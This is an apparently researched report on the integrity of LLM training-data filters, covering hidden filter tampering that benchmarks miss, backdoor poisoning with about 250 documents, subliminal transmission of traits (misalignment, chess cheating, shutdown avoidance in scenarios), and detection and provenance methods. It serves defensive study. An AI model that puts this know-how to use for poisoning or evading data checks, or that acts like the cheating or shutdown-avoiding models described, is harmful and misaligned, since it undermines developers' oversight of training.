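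Many evaluations dilute the loss further. Averaging over eight benchmarks reduces it to about 0.01 points. Penedo's team used at most 1,000 questions from each of the longer benchmarks, and a sample of that size would include only about three of the subject's 40 questions. A 30-point loss on one subject would lower this benchmark's score by a full point only if the subject supplied about 470 of the 14,000 questions.

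Scoring each subject separately helps reveal tampering. A fall from 28 to 16 correct answers out of 40 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But if the developer split the benchmark into 350 subjects of 40 questions each, chance would produce a fall that large in one or two of them. The developer would then have two or three suspicious subjects, including the one affected by tampering, to retest with new questions.

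### Small models have less to lose

The example assumes that a model trained on untampered data answers questions on the subject fairly accurately. The small models in an ablation run may score no better than chance even with that data, in which case a filter that removes the subject would not lower their scores.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from training data. Their smaller models did so badly on medical exam questions, even without filtering, that no one could tell from the scores whether the filter worked. Models with 1.8 billion parameters, about the size of Hugging Face's test models, also did poorly when trained on ordinary FineWeb text, so Rathi and Radford switched to FineWeb-Edu to get a usable signal.

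A small model may learn almost nothing about a rare subject even if the filter keeps every page. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies into FineWeb-Edu and tested whether models could complete facts such as a person's birthplace. Models with 70 million parameters got almost none right when biographies made up a quarter of the training text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. Longer training didn't help. At a 20% share, one of these models still got almost none right after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

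Gu's team argues that a model uses its limited capacity where doing so reduces the overall loss most. A model below a certain size therefore learns general web text and ignores the biographies, but above that size it suddenly learns most of them. Someone could delete every biography without changing a small model's answers, while a larger model would lose nearly all of that knowledge. Real subjects may be easier to learn than these invented facts, which have no connection to anything else in the data. Still, the team warns that small models' results on a small domain may provide almost no information about how larger models would perform.

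### Filters that remove a subject openly

Some researchers have openly removed a subject from language models' training data as a safety measure, as Maiwald's team did with viral proteins, and then measured what the models lost. Their results are the best available evidence of what a concealed filter could do.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This cut 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter second stage. Their weak filter was the same in pretraining, but in the second stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored some of them. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

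| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat knowledge, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat knowledge, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

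Guessing would score 25% on either biothreat test. When the models couldn't see and compare the answer options, the strong filter lowered their score to 25%. Their average score on general benchmarks fell by only half a point.

The weak filter removed nearly as much biothreat knowledge, yet the model trained with it averaged almost two points higher on general benchmarks than the model trained with no filter. A developer who chose by average score would have picked the weak filter. Almost all of the lead comes from LAMBADA, which seems to be a noisy test, since the unfiltered model's score on it is 47.1% in this comparison but 51.9% in another table in the paper.

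In a mixed test set, only 44% of the documents the word list flagged were about the target subject, so the strong filter probably also discarded a lot of harmless science. This may partly explain the 1.7-point drop on MMLU, which includes biology questions. But a drop of that size could also be noise, so it would have been weak grounds for an investigation.

For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed text about AI from the pretraining data for a model of the same size. Their word lists flagged 9.30% of the data, which they replaced with other documents from the same collection. After further training to follow instructions, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven capability tests and the unfiltered model averaged 0.49. Both scored 0.53 on MMLU. The biggest gap, 0.28 against 0.33, was on a test of spelling and other character-level skills. The team couldn't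 afford to repeat its runs with other seeds, so this gap may be due to chance.

The same filter changed how the models behaved. Tice's team wrote scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. Before the instruction training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. The researchers welcomed this drop, but none of the seven capability tests would have revealed it, or an increase.

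Rathi and Radford's filter worked on single tokens, so it could remove the medical words from a page and keep the rest. With this filter, their largest models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Scores in biology fell slightly, and those in other subjects didn't noticeably change. Counting the documents on each subject wouldn't reveal such a filter, because the documents are still there. In one version, even the medical words stay in the data, but the model doesn't learn to predict them. A developer who allows token-level filtering should therefore count, by subject, the tokens the model learns to predict.

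### What this implies for a concealed filter

If someone had secretly installed either of the two document filters, a developer comparing average benchmark scores would probably have approved it. A tamperer targeting one company or town would need to remove far less than 8% of the documents, and would change the average even less.

This is an inference, because nobody in these studies hid a filter from the people evaluating it. The filters would also have failed other checks, since removing nearly every page on virology would stand out in a count of the remaining pages by subject, or in a comparison with a trusted copy of the filter.

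### Letting harmful documents through

An attacker could also make a filter keep documents it should remove. They could replace the filter with a less accurate one or interfere with its development, for example by corrupting its training data (Banerjee and Aarne, *AI Integrity*, 2026).

Very few documents may be enough to do harm. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents linking a trigger phrase to random text. Models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 such documents, but none did so reliably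 with 100.

The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent, so an ordinary benchmark would not show the documents' effect.

Anthropic notes that producing gibberish is low-stakes, and that the result may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Training on more clean text also weakened a similar backdoor that Souly's team tested. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors from a tiny fraction of the pretraining data survived three stages of otherwise clean training.

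Souly's team put the documents straight into the training data, so the study doesn't show whether a filter would have stopped them. Some evidence suggests that one might. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) created poisoned text that would let a dataset's owner detect whether someone else had trained on it. A standard quality classifier from Nvidia rated every sample of this text as low quality. But the samples were close to gibberish and the team hadn't tried to disguise them, so better-written samples might have passed.

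If the classifier had failed, benchmark scores would not have revealed the poisoning. The clean model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 36.5 on HellaSwag, and the poisoned ones scored between 36.1 and 36.4. On ARC, the clean model scored 28.7 and the poisoned ones between 27.8 and 29.9. A working classifier is a real defence against this kind of attack, but disabling it would not show in the scores.

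Even a small loss of accuracy could matter. If a filter catches 99.9% of harmful documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must publish about 250,000. If it catches 99%, the attacker needs to publish only about 25,000. Banerjee and Aarne use similar arithmetic to argue that filters need extraordinary accuracy. The calculation assumes that each document passes or fails independently, but documents written to one pattern may all pass or all fail, as they did in the *Winter Soldier* test. A filter's overall catch rate is therefore a poor guide to how many documents it will catch in a particular attack.

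An outsider may not need to tamper with the filter. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) considers attackers who run publicly released filters on their own text before posting it online.

### Experiments and real incidents

All of these results come from researchers who deliberately changed their own models' training data, so they aren't evidence that anyone has secretly altered a developer's filter. The results show that a filter can remove a subject, or miss a few hundred documents, with little effect on average scores.

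Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks on AI systems' integrity are already happening, but their example is an attack through the training data, not tampering with a filter. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that became part of the training data for DeepSeek R1, a language model from China. The text let users bypass the model's safety training. The filter may have worked as its developers intended.

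The evidence in this report includes no documented case of a tampered data filter. This is only weakly reassuring, because a developer that relied on average benchmark scores might never notice the tampering, and one that did might not disclose it.

### Testing one subject at a time

A developer can find a subject missing from the training data by measuring held-out loss by topic, which is how well the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. Rathi and Radford measured it on medical articles, biology articles, and papers from other fields such as physics and philosophy. They removed stray medical passages from the non-medical sets and stray non-medical passages from the medical set.

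Loss gives far more information than exam questions do. Forty questions provide only 40 right or wrong answers, while 40 articles of 1,000 tokens each provide 40,000 predictions to compare, although neighbouring predictions aren't independent. Rathi and Radford could measure the effect of filtering in models with as few as 61 million parameters, and the effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered text needed only about a thirtieth of the compute to match the medical loss of a model trained with document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 of the compute to match one trained with medical tokens removed.

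The test text has to come from outside the filtered dataset. If the developer sets aside part of that dataset for testing, the test will be missing the same subject as the training data.

Loss can also fail to reveal missing data in very small models. Gu and colleagues saw the same sudden jumps in loss as in accuracy, so a model below the critical size may show no gap. A sensible precaution is to deliberately remove a harmless subject of similar size and check that the test detects the removal. If it doesn't, finding no gap on other subjects is only weak evidence that their data is intact.

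Exam questions on rare subjects are easier to interpret than loss, but they take a lot of work. A developer would need about 115 questions per subject to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 40% on one of 350 subjects, after correcting for the number of tests. For a weaker model whose accuracy falls from 35% to 25%, the developer would need about 900 per subject.

A test's format can also hide the effect of filtering. O'Brien's team found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original biothreat test, and that three other models could all answer 405 of its 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question. The team excluded those 405 questions from its multiple-choice results. The filtered models also did well when given a passage containing the answer, so a reading test would miss the gap in their knowledge.

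Each of these tests needs a model for comparison. A model trained on unfiltered data isn't ideal, because a legitimate quality filter also removes most pages on many subjects. A better comparison is a model trained on data from the same pool, selected by a filter with a similar purpose but a different annotator and different staff. If only one of the two models is weak on a subject, the developer has reason to examine what each filter did with pages on that subject. The gap doesn't prove tampering, because legitimate filters also differ, as the SmolLM2 comparison of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM showed. Counting the pages each filter kept on a subject takes much less compute than training two models, so it makes sense to do the count first.

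Keeping the test subjects secret stops a tamperer from sparing exactly those subjects. But it doesn't make the test broader, so 350 subjects picked at random from a very long list would still probably miss the affected one. The subjects also have to be kept secret from colleagues who can change the filter, since they are best placed to tamper with it.

### Planting known harmful documents

None of these subject tests would find a backdoor, because the developer doesn't know the trigger. Phrases similar to the trigger may also fail to activate the backdoor, as happened in some of the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

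The developer can instead test the filter directly. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting documents that a working filter should catch, and treating any that get through as a sign that someone may have compromised it. With 1,000 planted documents, a filter that catches 99.9% would miss about one, and one that catches 99% would miss about ten. An alarm set at four or more misses would detect the weaker filter about 99% of the time and go off falsely for the stronger one about 2% of the time. Before training starts, the developer must remove any planted documents that got through.

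The planted documents should be varied, and the people who maintain the filter shouldn't know which they are. Even then, a filter altered to admit documents with one unusual pattern would catch all 1,000 unless one of them matched that pattern.

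## Can data that passes inspection still transmit a model's traits?

Planted documents test whether a filter recognises harmful text, but training data can also pass on a behaviour without containing anything harmful. In experiments, models have picked up another model's traits from lists of numbers, code and everyday answers that never mention those traits. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and it matters to any developer who trains on model-generated text.

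### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described the effect in *Subliminal Learning*, a preprint from July 2025 that the journal Nature published in revised form in April 2026. The main experiment had four steps:

1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that isn't a plain list of numbers in the right format.
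4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, and ask for its favourite animal.

Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on a small dataset. The student never received the instruction about owls.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. All of these students had trained on number lists, so the lists alone can't explain the difference.

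Teachers also transmitted preferences through code, and harmful traits through lists of numbers. Cloud's team used teachers that gave misaligned answers and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teachers' lists, but the students still became misaligned. Students also became misaligned when they trained on a misaligned teacher's written reasoning about maths problems, even though the team had kept only correct and harmless-looking reasoning.

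The researchers read many examples and found no sign of the traits. Language models asked to classify the data couldn't reliably detect the traits either.

Transmission mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Traits did pass in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. The numbers therefore seem to carry patterns specific to a base model, not a meaning that any reader could learn to decode.

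### Why copying numbers can copy a preference

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains this. If a student starts with the same weights its teacher started with, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the student has weights *θ* and the teacher has weights *θ* + *d*, where *d* is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the model's output on the training prompts. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. To shrink that difference, a training step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this step and *d* is:

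*d*ᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = η|*Jd*|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. It points towards the teacher unless the change *d* has no effect on the training prompts.

In a toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, the number output is *a* + 0.1*b* and the preference for owls is *b*. Raising the teacher's *b* by 1 raises its number output by 0.1. A student that takes one training step toward this output, with learning rate η, raises *a* by 0.1η and *b* by 0.01η, so its preference for owls grows slightly. In a model from another family, the number output might be *a* − 0.1*b*, and copying the same numbers would lower *b*.

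The theorem covers only one small step, while real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may not stay aligned with the teacher, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. The theorem also puts no lower limit on the size of the effect, so a student could move towards its teacher without changing a single answer.

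Cloud's team found a large effect in a small image classifier. The student learned to recognise handwritten digits even though its training included no digit images and none of the teacher's digit predictions.

### Is the effect an artifact of one training method?

Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a correction that is added to each weight matrix. This correction is the product of two thin matrices. Their shared dimension, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be.

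Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026) that the effect depends on this method. Transmission was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% when there was none. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (June 2026) also reports no transmission in three models when all the weights were trained.

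Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied in November, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, that Nief's team had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a much higher one. When Feng's team tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transmitted the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher told to love cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

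The second student needed more data. With 500,000 lists, transmission was strong at every rank the team tried, and also when the team trained all the weights. At higher ranks, repeating 10,000 lists 40 times had less effect than training twice on 25,800 different ones.

Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that brought out the trait most, so their figures show what is possible and may overstate the effect in a typical run. The figures do show that transmission doesn't require LoRA. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reached the same conclusion in October. It also found transmission between models that didn't share starting weights, pretraining text, size or architecture, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

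Nief's team was right that the effect is sensitive to training choices. A dataset can therefore look harmless in a developer's test run and still transmit a trait in the real one. Pretraining updates all the weights using a huge amount of unique text, a condition that helped transmission in Feng's experiments. But it also mixes text from many sources, and these experiments don't show how much of the effect would remain after such mixing.

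### More complicated traits, and neighbouring ones

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more complex than a favourite animal. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. The students' counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

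Another experiment trained students on number lists from a teacher model that cheated in a computer chess game. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for control students. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which gave them more information than plain text would.

A student model may gain another trait more strongly than the one its teacher was given. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals and measured how much each of the 30 answers gained in the student. In 75.3% of 900 tests, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, when the teacher's favourite colour was emerald, "green" could gain more than "emerald".

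If the gains had been random, that figure would have been about 97%, so the teacher's trait still did far better than chance. But the other gains were concentrated among related answers, so a developer who suspects one bias should also test for similar ones.

### Choosing examples without writing any

An auxiliary model can also shift a student model's behaviour just by selecting its training data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) showed this with ordinary preference datasets, in which each example has a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. Training on such data makes a model more likely to produce the responses marked as better. The researchers wrote no examples themselves. Depending on which existing ones they kept, the trained models favoured a particular animal, replied in a language that was absent from the data,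 or took on a malicious persona.

The explanation relies on a regularity called log-linearity. The logarithm of the probability a model gives a response can be approximated by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. One list represents the model's instructions, and the other represents the prompt and response together. An instruction such as "reply in Spanish" therefore corresponds to a direction, and every training example, even one that has nothing to do with Spanish, points slightly along or against that direction.

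Each example has a tiny effect, but effects in the same direction add up. Suppose each selected example pushes the model by a random amount with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1. After 100 examples, the total push averages 5 with a standard deviation of 10, too small to distinguish from chance. After 10,000, it averages 500 with a standard deviation of 100. In an unselected dataset, pushes in opposite directions would largely cancel.

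This signal passes readily between model families, unlike the signal in number lists. In their lecture notes on the result, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) attribute this to different models representing prompts and responses in similar ways.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a small model to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs to instill either sycophancy or misalignment. They then trained five student models on the selected pairs. Four of the students were unrelated to the selecting model, but all five showed more of the intended trait than students trained on a random selection.

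This result applies directly to quality classifiers and many annotators, because they only select examples. Each selected example is genuine, unaltered text, so a reviewer could reasonably approve every one and miss the problem, which lies in the combination of examples and isn't visible in any single one.

However, this evidence comes from fine-tuning, and none of the experiments filtered web text. They used pairs of responses, selected by a method designed to produce the effect. Aden-Ali's team expects selection to work less well on datasets without such pairs, because those datasets tend to be less varied. Someone tampering with a web filter would also have less freedom to choose documents, because the filter must still serve its stated purpose. It is not yet known whether a quality classifier could shift a pretrained model's behaviour in this way, by accident or by design. Developers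 who already train one small model on kept documents and another on a random sample could look for such a shift by comparing the models' behaviour as well as their benchmark scores.

### Judging data in isolation

Developers can't rely on cleaning up suspect text either. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) notes that some harmful data has survived both content screening and paraphrasing in tests.

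Checking each batch of data separately can also give the wrong answer. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In one experiment, a student model fine-tuned only on number lists poisoned to make it answer in German never did so. When the team added clean lists in the same format, the student answered in German 72% of the time, but only when the prompt contained a trigger. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone didn't produce this behaviour.

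The likely reason is that clean examples of the same task show that the behaviour belongs to the trigger, whereas poisoned examples alone could also tie it to the task. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data brought the rate back to zero.

The language experiments covered only fine-tuning of two small models, so they don't show what would happen in pretraining. Still, developers who test a new source of data should test it both alone and in the mixture that the real model will train on.

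### Recovering the hidden trait in words

Two recent methods look for a trait without knowing what it is. The first, by Hu and colleagues, tries to recover the instruction that shaped the data. For a given system prompt, the model's average loss on the teacher's data has two parts:

loss = unpredictability of the teacher's outputs + mismatch between this prompt and the teacher's

The first part is the same for every prompt, and the second is zero for the teacher's own prompt. So the prompt that best predicts the data should be the one that produced it.

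Nobody can try every prompt, so the researchers start with a "soft prompt", a set of numbers that takes the place of the system prompt. They adjust the numbers until the model predicts the data as well as possible, then ask the model to repeat its system prompt in words. They build the answer one sentence at a time and keep the versions with the lowest loss.

The table gives averages for number lists from teachers with four different favourite animals. The last column shows how often a model given each prompt names the animal.

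| System prompt | Loss on the number lists | Names the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own | 0.410 | 98% |
| Recovered by the new method | 0.437 | 88% |
| Recovered by an earlier method | 0.449 | 38% |
| None | 0.523 | 4% |

The recovered prompt named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 7 of 20 for the earlier method and none for seven other methods.

The new method also worked on most of the selected preference data. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that pointed to the intended trait. On randomly selected data, the prompts were nearly always generic, so false positives were rare.

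The method was much less reliable when the researchers had given the teacher its trait by altering its internal activity instead of its prompt. This is a concern for detecting tampering, because someone who alters an annotator's weights may leave no instruction to recover. The method also found traits in data that had barely changed any student's behaviour, so a positive result is a reason to investigate the data's source but doesn't prove that training on the data would do harm.

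### Finding the trait in the weights

The second method examines trained students. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and record how each copy's weights change. They assume that the trait changes the weights by a similar amount every time, while the skills that each task teaches vary. Their estimate of the trait's direction is:

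direction ∝ *S*⁻¹ × average weight change

where *S* measures how much the weight changes vary between datasets. In the simplest case, this divides each component's average by its variance. Suppose the trait component averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a skill component averages 5 with a standard deviation of 3. The plain average is dominated by the skill. After division by the variance, the trait scores 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 and the skill scores 5 ÷ 9, or about 0.6.

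The team created ten datasets for each favourite animal, including number lists, lists of colours or names, code, reasoning and news summaries. It also trained control students on data from a teacher with a neutral prompt. Transmission varied widely. Students trained on news summaries picked up a preference for whales almost every time but never picked up a preference for giraffes.

To test the method fairly, the team calculated the direction from nine students and applied it to the tenth. Subtracting the right amount removed the preference and barely changed performance on the task. When the team subtracted about five to eight times the full amount, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer could discover the trait without guessing it first.

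The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find, so a person still has to work out what the direction does. It also needs several datasets from the same teacher and might miss a trait that appears in only some of them, which could happen with a backdoor. Egan's team tested it on only one model, with one LoRA rank and only animal preferences. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* that another method identified nearly every student's trait from that student's weights alone.

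### Testing the student

Most developers will find it easier to test how a trained student model behaves. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that unsafe behaviour passed from teacher to student through filtered data, and it recommends testing both models in ambiguous situations.

The developer needs a control to compare with the student. For generated text, the control could be a student trained on a neutral model's answers to the same prompts. For selected text, it could be a student trained on a random selection of the same size. If a behaviour appears in 2% of the control's answers and 5% of the student's, the developer would need about 590 independent answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. As with ablation runs, the developer should repeat the training with several seeds.

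The choice of questions also affects whether a test detects the trait. Many of the students Feng's team trained answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite in everyday answers. The team recommends both asking direct questions and counting unprompted mentions. It also found that the probability a student assigns to the trait starts to rise before the trait appears in its answers. Given Nief's results, the tests should also use the system prompts that the finished model will have.

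A behavioural test can still miss a trait with a narrow trigger. One teacher in the *Beyond Owls* experiments answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts containing the female names its teacher had learned, and to none containing male names. A developer whose test prompts contained no female names would have missed this behaviour.

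### Using an unrelated model

A simple precaution is to generate training text with a model from a different family than the student. In Cloud's experiments, this stopped most transmission through number lists. Feng and colleagues also found weak transmission between families, so some risk remains. The precaution offers little protection against selection effects, which pass readily between families.

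Developers also need to know which models are related. Two models with different names may come from the same earlier model, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o probably do. The Nature version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, extends the warning to base models that merely behave alike. It suggests that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data came from, as well as how the models behave. To trace the data, a developer needs a reliable record of which model wrote, labelled or selected each document.

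## How can a developer prove which model produced which scores?

A record of which model scored each document is useful only if it identifies the model exactly, and a name rarely does that. Developers can pin and sign the model's files, but they also have to record the settings used with it. Someone has to repeat some of the scoring to show that the stored scores came from that model.

### One name, several models

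Hugging Face keeps each shared model in a repository that its owner can change at any time. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) studied 52,227 language models and found that owners often changed the weights without saying so in the name or documentation. Version numbers didn't help much, because major and minor versions didn't differ significantly in the kinds of change they contained.

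According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, its software loads the "main" branch of a repository by default, and that branch can change. A developer can instead request a specific commit, a saved state of the repository with its own identifier, which is called pinning. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends pinning for models that come with their own code, since that code may change too.

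Pinning a commit also protects against a replaced model. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, warns that attackers can re-register an abandoned account name and put a malicious model at the old address. A request for the pinned commit should then fail because the new repository doesn't contain it.

Companies that host models often offer both a fixed, dated name and a general name that can later refer to a newer version. Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, searched the code of 200 open-source systems that use language models. They found that 72 didn't specify a fixed version and 73 didn't set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. If the default temperature changed, the results could change too. Few of these systems are likely to be data filters, but an annotator called in the same way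 would have the same problems.

### What checksums and signatures prove

A checksum is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single weight in a model file changes the string. A developer who records the checksum when testing a classifier can later confirm that the same file is about to score the web. But someone who can replace both the file and the recorded checksum can hide the swap.

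A publisher can digitally sign a model's files with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard that lists the checksums of all the files and signs the whole list once. The list can include the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so nobody can swap it undetected while leaving the weights alone. NVIDIA signs every model version in its own catalogue this way, and IBM offers signatures for its Granite models as an experimental feature.

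| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned commit | Which saved version the developer requested | Who made that version |
| Checksum | The file matches the one recorded earlier | Whether the record itself is genuine |
| Signature | The key's holder approved these exact files | Whether the model was sound when signed |

If an employee tampers with a classifier before the company signs it, the signature will still be valid. A signature also doesn't connect the model to any score, so a developer could have a correctly signed classifier and a table of scores that came from a different classifier.

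### A hosted classifier that changed

A developer using a hosted classifier can't check its files. The best-documented example is Perspective, the toxicity scorer used in several of the studies above. In 2020, researchers published about 99,000 short prompts with their Perspective scores. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the same prompts in February 2023. The number scoring above 0.5, the cut-off for toxic text, fell by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676 (the paper's text gives 49%). A filter with that threshold would have removed 22% of the prompts in 2020 and 12% in 2023.

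The team also rescored text from 37 language models on a public benchmark that was about six months old. The main toxicity result changed for 13 of them, and one model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, retrained the model without offering fixed versions or a list of changes. The 2020, 2022 and 2023 Perspective results in earlier sections may therefore come from different models. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw published more about its tool than its competitors did about theirs, so the tool's faults are easier to see.

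Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. After that, outsiders won't be able to reproduce a Perspective score unless Jigsaw releases the model.

Pozzobon's team recommends recording the date of every score and regularly rescoring a fixed control set. About one prompt in ten crossed the classification threshold between 2020 and 2023, so a control set of 30 random prompts would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one that did. If the control scores change, the developer should rescore the data and rerun the paired-input tests.

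### One changed setting

An unchanged model can also give different scores if other steps in the pipeline change. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on a web-filtering pipeline, compares programs that extract text from web pages. From the same 10,000 archive files, one program produced 54.6 billion tokens of English text and another produced 35.5 billion. A classifier would therefore receive different text for many of the same pages.

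Truncation matters too. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that its published documentation left out.

Numerical precision alone can change whether a document passes a filter. Unless the developer chooses a number format, Hugging Face's software takes one from the model's configuration file. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 2 and 4 are spaced 1/64 apart, so a score of 2.495 rounds to 2.5, which is enough to pass FineWeb-Edu's filter.

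The recorded threshold also has to be exact. The *FLUX* pipeline uses DCLM's classifier with a threshold of 0.025119, while DCLM used 0.018112. A developer who rounded scores to two decimal places would store 0.02 for pages scoring 0.016 and 0.024, and couldn't tell which one passed DCLM's threshold.

*FLUX* also includes a full example of one changed setting. The pipeline keeps a page as English if a language classifier gives it at least 0.65. The developers tried scoring the whole text at once, and scoring each line separately and averaging the results by length. The paper illustrates the difference with two mixed pages:

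| Page | Whole text | Average of lines |
|---|---|---|
| 800 bytes of English, 200 of French | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 400 bytes of English, 600 of French | 0.70 | 0.38 |

On the second page, the English lines score 0.80 and the French lines 0.10, so the average is (400 × 0.80 + 600 × 0.10) ÷ 1,000 = 0.38. The page passes with one method and fails with the other. Across 10,000 archive files, scoring whole texts kept 49.4 million documents and averaging line scores kept 47.0 million, so the setting changed at least 2.4 million decisions. A log that recorded only the classifier's name, checksum and threshold would be identical for both runs.

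### A minimal record

Most settings stay the same throughout a scoring run, so the developer can store them once per run and record the run number with each score.

| Once per run | For each document |
|---|---|
| Model commit, checksums and signer | Run number |
| Tokenizer, text extractor and software versions | Position of the page in the web archive |
| Prompt, temperature and maximum input length | Checksum of the exact text scored |
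| Number format and type of chip | Score before any rounding |
| Threshold and how the score is applied | Step that removed the document, if any |
| Date and person responsible | |

The part for each document takes up about 60 bytes, more than half of them for the checksum. For the 252.6 billion web documents that Olmo 3 started with, that comes to about 15 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

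Someone who can edit both the scores and the record can make them agree, so the developer should sign each finished batch of records and keep a copy that the people running the filter can't change.

### Rescoring a sample

To test whether the record is true, a second team can repeat some of the scoring:

1. The filter team signs and hands over all its scores before anyone chooses the sample.
2. Someone outside that team picks documents at random from the whole pool, including discards.
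3. On separate machines, the second team downloads the pinned model, checks its signature and extracts each text again from the archived page.
4. It scores the texts with the recorded settings and lists every score that differs by more than a set tolerance, along with every changed decision.

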